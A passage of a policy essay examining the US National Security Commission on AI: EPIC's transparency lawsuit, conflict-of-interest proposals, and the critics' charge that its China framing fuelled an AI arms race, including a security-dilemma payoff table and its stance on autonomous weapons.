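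EPIC used the new openness to send the commission comments asking for "express, binding limits on the use of AI". The final report went part of the way. Besides the risk assessments and independent auditor that EPIC welcomed, the commission recommended:

- better privacy notices and privacy impact assessments from federal agencies
- a stronger role in overseeing AI for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs
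- a task force to recommend legal restrictions on the use of AI

EPIC wanted Congress to set limits at once and warned the commission not to "kick the can down the road". The commission instead proposed that a task force work out what the limits should be.

The lawsuit clearly changed how the commission worked, but it is difficult to say whether it improved the advice in the report. By May 2019, before EPIC sued, the commission had already started a project on the responsible use of AI and recruited two AI ethicists to advise on it. But EPIC (2020) pointed out that a briefing on best practices the commission received in early 2019 had no recommendations on transparency or public participation.

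### Proposals for future commissions

Open meetings would not have revealed what the members owned. Schmidt's financial disclosure form stayed secret even after EPIC had won under both laws, so addressing conflicts of interest requires separate rules.

Senator Warren's Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act, first introduced in 2018, would require officials to recuse themselves from matters that could benefit them or a recent employer or client, and would ban senior officials from owning individual stocks. Congress has not passed it. Because it covers recent employers, the recusal rule could have applied to Schmidt even after he stopped advising Alphabet in 2020, if it covered members of temporary commissions. The bill's requirements to publish tax returns are aimed at candidates and elected officials, and would not have made his disclosure form public.

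A proposal for a new commission has made the question practical again. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) called on Congress to create a bipartisan body that would advise on how to regulate AI and issue its first report within six months. Zoë Baird is a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, and a former adviser to the Secretary of Commerce. She wants the members to include congressional leaders, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the private sector and the public interest.

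The private-sector members would include AI developers, who would be advising on rules for their own companies. Their conflict would be more direct than that of the NSCAI's executives. The public-interest members would be an improvement on the NSCAI, which had nobody from a privacy or consumer group. But Baird does not discuss open meetings, financial disclosure or recusal.

Her timetable makes those omissions more serious. EPIC won the ruling on open meetings eight months after filing its suit, so a new commission could deliver its first report before a similar suit succeeded. FOIA might not apply if Congress placed the commission in the legislative branch, since McFadden's 2019 ruling depended on the words "in the executive branch". Congress could settle the matter in advance by writing the duties into the law that creates the commission. It did this in 2019 for a council on antibiotic-resistant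 bacteria by stating that FACA "shall apply".

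## The charge that the commission fuelled an AI arms race

Critics also accuse the commission of making the world more dangerous by presenting AI as a contest that the United States had to win against China. This charge doesn't depend on anyone's finances, since advice can start an arms race even if the people giving it have nothing to gain, and a warning about China may be right even if they profit from it.

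The argument has four steps: the commission cast AI as a contest with China, it exaggerated China's strength or ambitions, its framing changed American policy, and that change made a race more likely. The first step is well supported, and the last is mostly conjecture.

Two articles from March 2021 accuse the commission by name of fuelling an AI arms race: Salon's *Big Tech is fueling an AI "arms race"* and The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*. Klare (2021) gave a more balanced account for the Arms Control Association in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. Most scholars writing on the subject since then have criticized the wider idea of an AI race, so their findings apply to the commission only indirectly.

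### Arms races and the security dilemma

In an arms race, rival states build up their military power in response to each other. Economic competition is less dangerous because both countries can grow richer while competing for customers. Companies also race each other, often within one country. AI is hard to classify because a system that a company builds for its customers may also help an army. Most AI breakthroughs come from industry, unlike those in nuclear weapons, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*.

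Arms-race framing treats AI as a single contest between states that one side must win. Critics worry about this framing because of the security dilemma, in which one state acts to protect itself and a rival, alarmed, responds in a way that leaves both less safe.

Suppose two rival countries have each developed an AI system that picks military targets. Each can test its system for two more years or start using it now. Both would be better off if both kept testing, because an untested system might attack the wrong target and start a war. But neither wants to be the only one without a system in use. The table scores each outcome for one of the countries:

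| | Rival keeps testing | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps testing | 4 | 0 |
| Country rushes | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival is 80% likely to keep testing, then testing has an expected score of 3.2 and rushing 2.8, so it tests. If its estimate falls to 60%, testing scores 2.4 and rushing 2.6, so it rushes. Rushing becomes the better choice once the estimate drops below two-thirds. The country changes course because it trusts its rival less, even though neither country's goals have changed. A report that convinces a rival that the United States is about to rush could therefore help start a race, even if every statement in it is true.

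Reassurance works in this example because a country does worse by rushing alone than when both countries test. If rushing alone scored 5 instead of 3, each country would do better to rush whatever its rival did, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. The two would then probably need an agreement that each could verify. Much of the disagreement between the commission and its critics is about whether reassurance can work for AI.

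### The commission's language on China

The interim report of November 2019 was fairly mild. Its seven principles made global leadership in AI a national security priority, but they also called for recruiting foreign talent and keeping academic research free and open, according to Breaking Defense (2019). The members had not yet agreed on the hardest questions about China, such as whether to exclude some foreign students or how far to work with foreign researchers who might be helping a repressive government. Axios' *The unanswered questions in America's AI strategy* noted that China was "on every tongue" at the commission's conference that week. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, told the audience it was a mistake to frame the competition as one between two countries. She still saw a contest, but between an authoritarian state and a coalition of democracies.

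The final report was more combative. Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". In the executive summary, NSCAI referred to a "race for AI supremacy", described China as "determined to win this contest", and warned that advances in AI "confer significant first-mover advantages".

Salon acknowledged that the term "arms race" does not appear in the commission's final report, but argued that the report's framing evoked one. Responsible Statecraft later claimed that the commission had "declared" an AI arms race, but the sentence it quoted as proof is only a warning that the United States would probably lose its lead to China within a decade if it did not act.

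The critics are still right that the commission framed AI as an arms race. The Nation pointed out that the commission compared AI to the arrival of missiles and proposed a second National Defense Education Act, modeled on the law Congress passed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Klare found "a distinct Cold War character" in the January 2021 draft.

The commission did allow for some cooperation. Schmidt and Work wanted to "race together with partners" on goals that benefit everyone, such as finding vaccines. VentureBeat reported that the commission also proposed regular high-level talks with China about emerging technology, partly to find ways to work together on problems like climate change.

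### Whether the commission exaggerated the threat

Jim Naureckas, who edits the magazine of the media watchdog group FAIR, told Salon that framing AI as an arms race was irresponsible and that the military industry has always used fear as a motivator. Salon compared the commission's warnings to the "missile gap", the mistaken Cold War belief that the Soviet Union had more and better missiles than the United States. It added that the United States spends about 2.7 times as much on its military as China does.

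The comparison is only partly fair. Believers in the missile gap thought the United States was already behind, whereas the commission thought the country was ahead in most respects but could lose its lead. Total military spending is also a poor measure of who leads in AI.

The commission's wording became slightly more careful over time. The draft that Klare quoted called China "already an AI peer", and the final report changed this to "an AI peer in many areas". Schmidt also disputed at least one claim that he thought understated the United States' position. In August 2019 he emailed the staff comments on a draft statement of the commission's beliefs, which EPIC (2021) obtained through its lawsuit. He wrote that China was investing in genomics but disagreed that the United States was not leading in the field.

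The forecast that China could overtake the United States within a decade runs to 2031, so it is too early to judge. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems later shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. As of late 2026, American companies still have the strongest public models. The best openly released models are Chinese and are some months behind.

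China's ambition to lead in AI is easier to document, and the commission did not invent or provoke it. In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In October 2018, five months before the commission's first full meeting, President Xi Jinping told senior officials that China must "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies.

China's aims for AI are more disputed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) argues that Chinese leaders mainly want to spread AI through the economy. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The government has also not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require. *Superintelligence and the Triple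 Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

This is good evidence against the claim, now common in Washington, that China is racing to build AGI. It is weaker evidence against the commission, whose final report was mostly about military power, chips and economic strength, areas where a country can try to lead without trying to build a superintelligence.

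### The effect on American policy

Transformer argues that the commission had a lasting influence on policy and personnel. The commission recommended tighter export controls on the equipment that makes advanced chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to that equipment and to the chips themselves. Jason Matheny, a commissioner, was among the officials whose work led to the controls.

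The connection is plausible, but Matheny's role is not clear evidence of it. The officials Transformer names had also worked together at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, so Matheny could have taken the idea from there to the White House. The commission may have been one of several groups in Washington that reached the same conclusion around the same time.

The idea of a race was already popular by then. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 about falling behind Chinese competitors. By July 2019, four months before the interim report, The Intercept (2019) was mocking the demand for "simply more AI" to beat China. Congress had also built the framing into the commission's mandate by directing it to look for ways to "maintain a technological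 advantage".

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, makes a narrower claim that fits this history better. It argues that the idea of an AI race began as an occasional talking point and became an established position backed by permanent organizations. As an example, it cites the commission's transformation into SCSP, with the same leaders and goals.

AI Now's main concern is that companies cite China to resist regulation. Abiri, a law professor, describes the same pattern since 2022 and calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that the sacrifice fails even as a security policy, because a lead of only months is not worth a permanent loss of safety rules. Both are criticising the wider arms-race narrative, not the commission specifically. The lobbying that AI Now describes came from Facebook, the US Chamber of Commerce and industry groups, while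 the commission recommended stronger privacy oversight. But Schmidt came close to the companies' argument in his August 2019 email, writing that some of the most innovative uses of AI would appear first in China because of its "lack of regulations". AI Now disputes this picture of China, which has passed a growing number of data protection laws.

In 2024, three years after the NSCAI closed, a different body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Critics of the AI race often cite this proposal. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence for it threadbare.

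### The effect on China

The argument also depends on evidence that China reacted. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing other countries' development. The remark sounds like a complaint about the export controls. In 2025 Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

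The conversation in Shanghai is a good example of the security dilemma, but it was about a document published four years after the commission's report. The ambassador's complaint could be traced to the commission only if the commission caused the export controls, which is uncertain.

The commission's advice on chips is a clearer example of how it could have alarmed China. In his August 2019 email, Schmidt, the commission's chair, wanted the United States to have a plan in case it lost its overseas chip supply, and said he knew China had the same worry. The commission went on to recommend that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips and limit the sale of chip-making equipment. Those steps may still have been wise, but they would make the American supply safer and China's less safe.

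Critics also face a difficulty if China is still not racing to build superintelligence, because the commission cannot yet have provoked it into doing so. They can reply that a race may still come, and that China has already responded in other ways, such as by trying harder to make its own chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race may still come and warn the United States not to provoke one. They say it could end with a rival overtaking the United States, with a war, or with humanity losing control of AI. They add that AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, so each side could easily misjudge the other's strength. The Bennett School of Public Policy's essay collection *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) also challenges the idea that AI is a zero-sum contest between two superpowers.

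To show that the commission changed American policy, researchers would need drafts or memos in which officials adopted a measure because of its report. For China, they would need plans or budgets that changed soon after the report came out in March 2021 and cited it, or testimony from officials who had read it. They would also have to separate the report's influence from the effects of the export controls and of progress in AI, which would have alarmed both governments anyway. Salon, The Nation and Transformer offer no such evidence. It may be a long time before anyone can, because Beijing's internal debates are secret and, as Abiri notes, scholars have to infer its motives from public statements and changes in its rules.

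### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and strike targets without further human intervention. They are a useful test of the charge because the commission had to take a position on an actual arms control proposal. It rejected a global ban in NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the final report, for three main reasons:

- Governments had discussed these weapons at the UN since 2014 without agreeing on a definition.
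- Nobody could verify compliance unless foreign inspectors could examine the code inside weapons at short notice, which states would refuse to allow.
- Promises from Russia and China would probably be "empty", so a ban would mainly restrain countries that obey international law, and could divide the United States from allies who signed it.

The commission also argued that well-designed autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths by identifying targets more accurately. It thought a human should authorize an attack, after which the weapon could complete the remaining steps by itself.

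The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and several dozen countries want a ban on autonomous weapons. Jack Poulson, a former Google employee, asked in Salon whether the government would give human rights groups as much say as "tech billionaires". The commission consulted civil society groups, but none had a vote. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the commission could have looked more closely at the danger to civilians, since the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target. This is a serious gap because the commission's argument depends on human commanders being accountable for what the weapon does.

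The commission's evidence about the United States' rivals was also thin. It said there was "little evidence" that Russia and China had careful testing procedures, but acknowledged that any such procedures would be secret. It did have some evidence of recklessness, including Russia's use of poorly performing robotic vehicles in Syria.

The commission rejected a ban on autonomous weapons partly because nobody could verify it, yet it wanted the United States, Russia and China to promise that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, which it admitted nobody could verify either. It explained that countries would have less reason to build risky launch systems if they were confident that others were not building them. The commission called this a prisoner's dilemma, but it is closer to the case in the table where trust is enough. The two positions are compatible if autonomous weapons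 give a country that cheats a real advantage and automated nuclear launch does not. The commission could have explained this more clearly, and campaigners could reply that a ban would also build trust.

Much of the chapter was about preventing escalation. Besides the nuclear pledge, the commission proposed:

- talks with Russia and China about how AI could affect a crisis
- an agreement on how autonomous systems should behave when they meet, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement
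- automated "tripwires" that would stop a system from escalating a conflict without human approval
- research on how to verify future arms control agreements
- safeguards against unauthorized use of autonomous weapons, which the United States might share with Russia and China

Klare reported that arms control experts urged several of these measures when they met the commission's representatives in November 2020, and that all of their recommendations went into the final report in some form. The commission rejected the treaty that campaigners wanted most, but it adopted much of what arms control experts asked for on nuclear escalation, which is strong evidence against the claim that it simply wanted to race.

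Governments have continued the UN talks in Geneva since the commission closed, and have asked a group of experts to work out elements of a possible agreement. The talks test the commission's belief that the problem of definition made negotiations impractical. They do not yet show that the commission was wrong, because governments have long disagreed about whether any rules should be binding. The United States has generally preferred nonbinding measures, which would be close to the international standards the commission recommended.

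### Research ties and Schmidt's views

The Nation predicted that the commission's program would shut down academic exchanges with China and force scholars with "even the slightest connection" to the country out of American universities. The commission's recommendations were less extreme. Klein, in *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, quoted its view that America could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce". The Nation acknowledged this later in the same article. Its worry that stricter visa checks and closer monitoring of research ties would lead to discrimination against Chinese scholars is more reasonable.

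Schmidt had defended openness in private before the interim report. In his August 2019 email, he accepted that foreign students might pass knowledge to their home countries, but wrote that "the gains broadly outweigh the losses" and asked the staff to collect the statistics and publish them. Part of his reasoning was competitive. He saw openness as one way for America to win, since Chinese researchers who stay in the United States are not doing their research in China.

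Supporters considered the commission's plan a sensible way to compete. Defense One's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence*, by two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, praised the final report as concrete and comprehensive. They had written their own technology strategy for competing with China, so they already agreed with the commission's basic aim. Their article discusses whether the plan would help the United States compete, but not how China might respond.

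Schmidt has since taken that problem more seriously. In March 2025 he published a paper with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, reported that they opposed a government crash program to build AGI, arguing that rivals would try to stop it and tensions would rise. They proposed a form of deterrence in which each country knows that others would sabotage its bid for sole control of advanced AI.

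The 2025 paper partly revised Schmidt's earlier view. In 2021 he wrote about winning and paid little attention to how China might react if the United States pulled far ahead. By 2025 he was warning that a bid for total dominance could cause the conflict it was meant to prevent, which is essentially the security dilemma. But the commission had never proposed a crash program to build AGI, so he was not retracting one of its recommendations. The paper also kept "competitiveness" as one of its three main aims, and two months earlier he had called for more American investment in open-source AI to counter the Chinese company DeepSeek.
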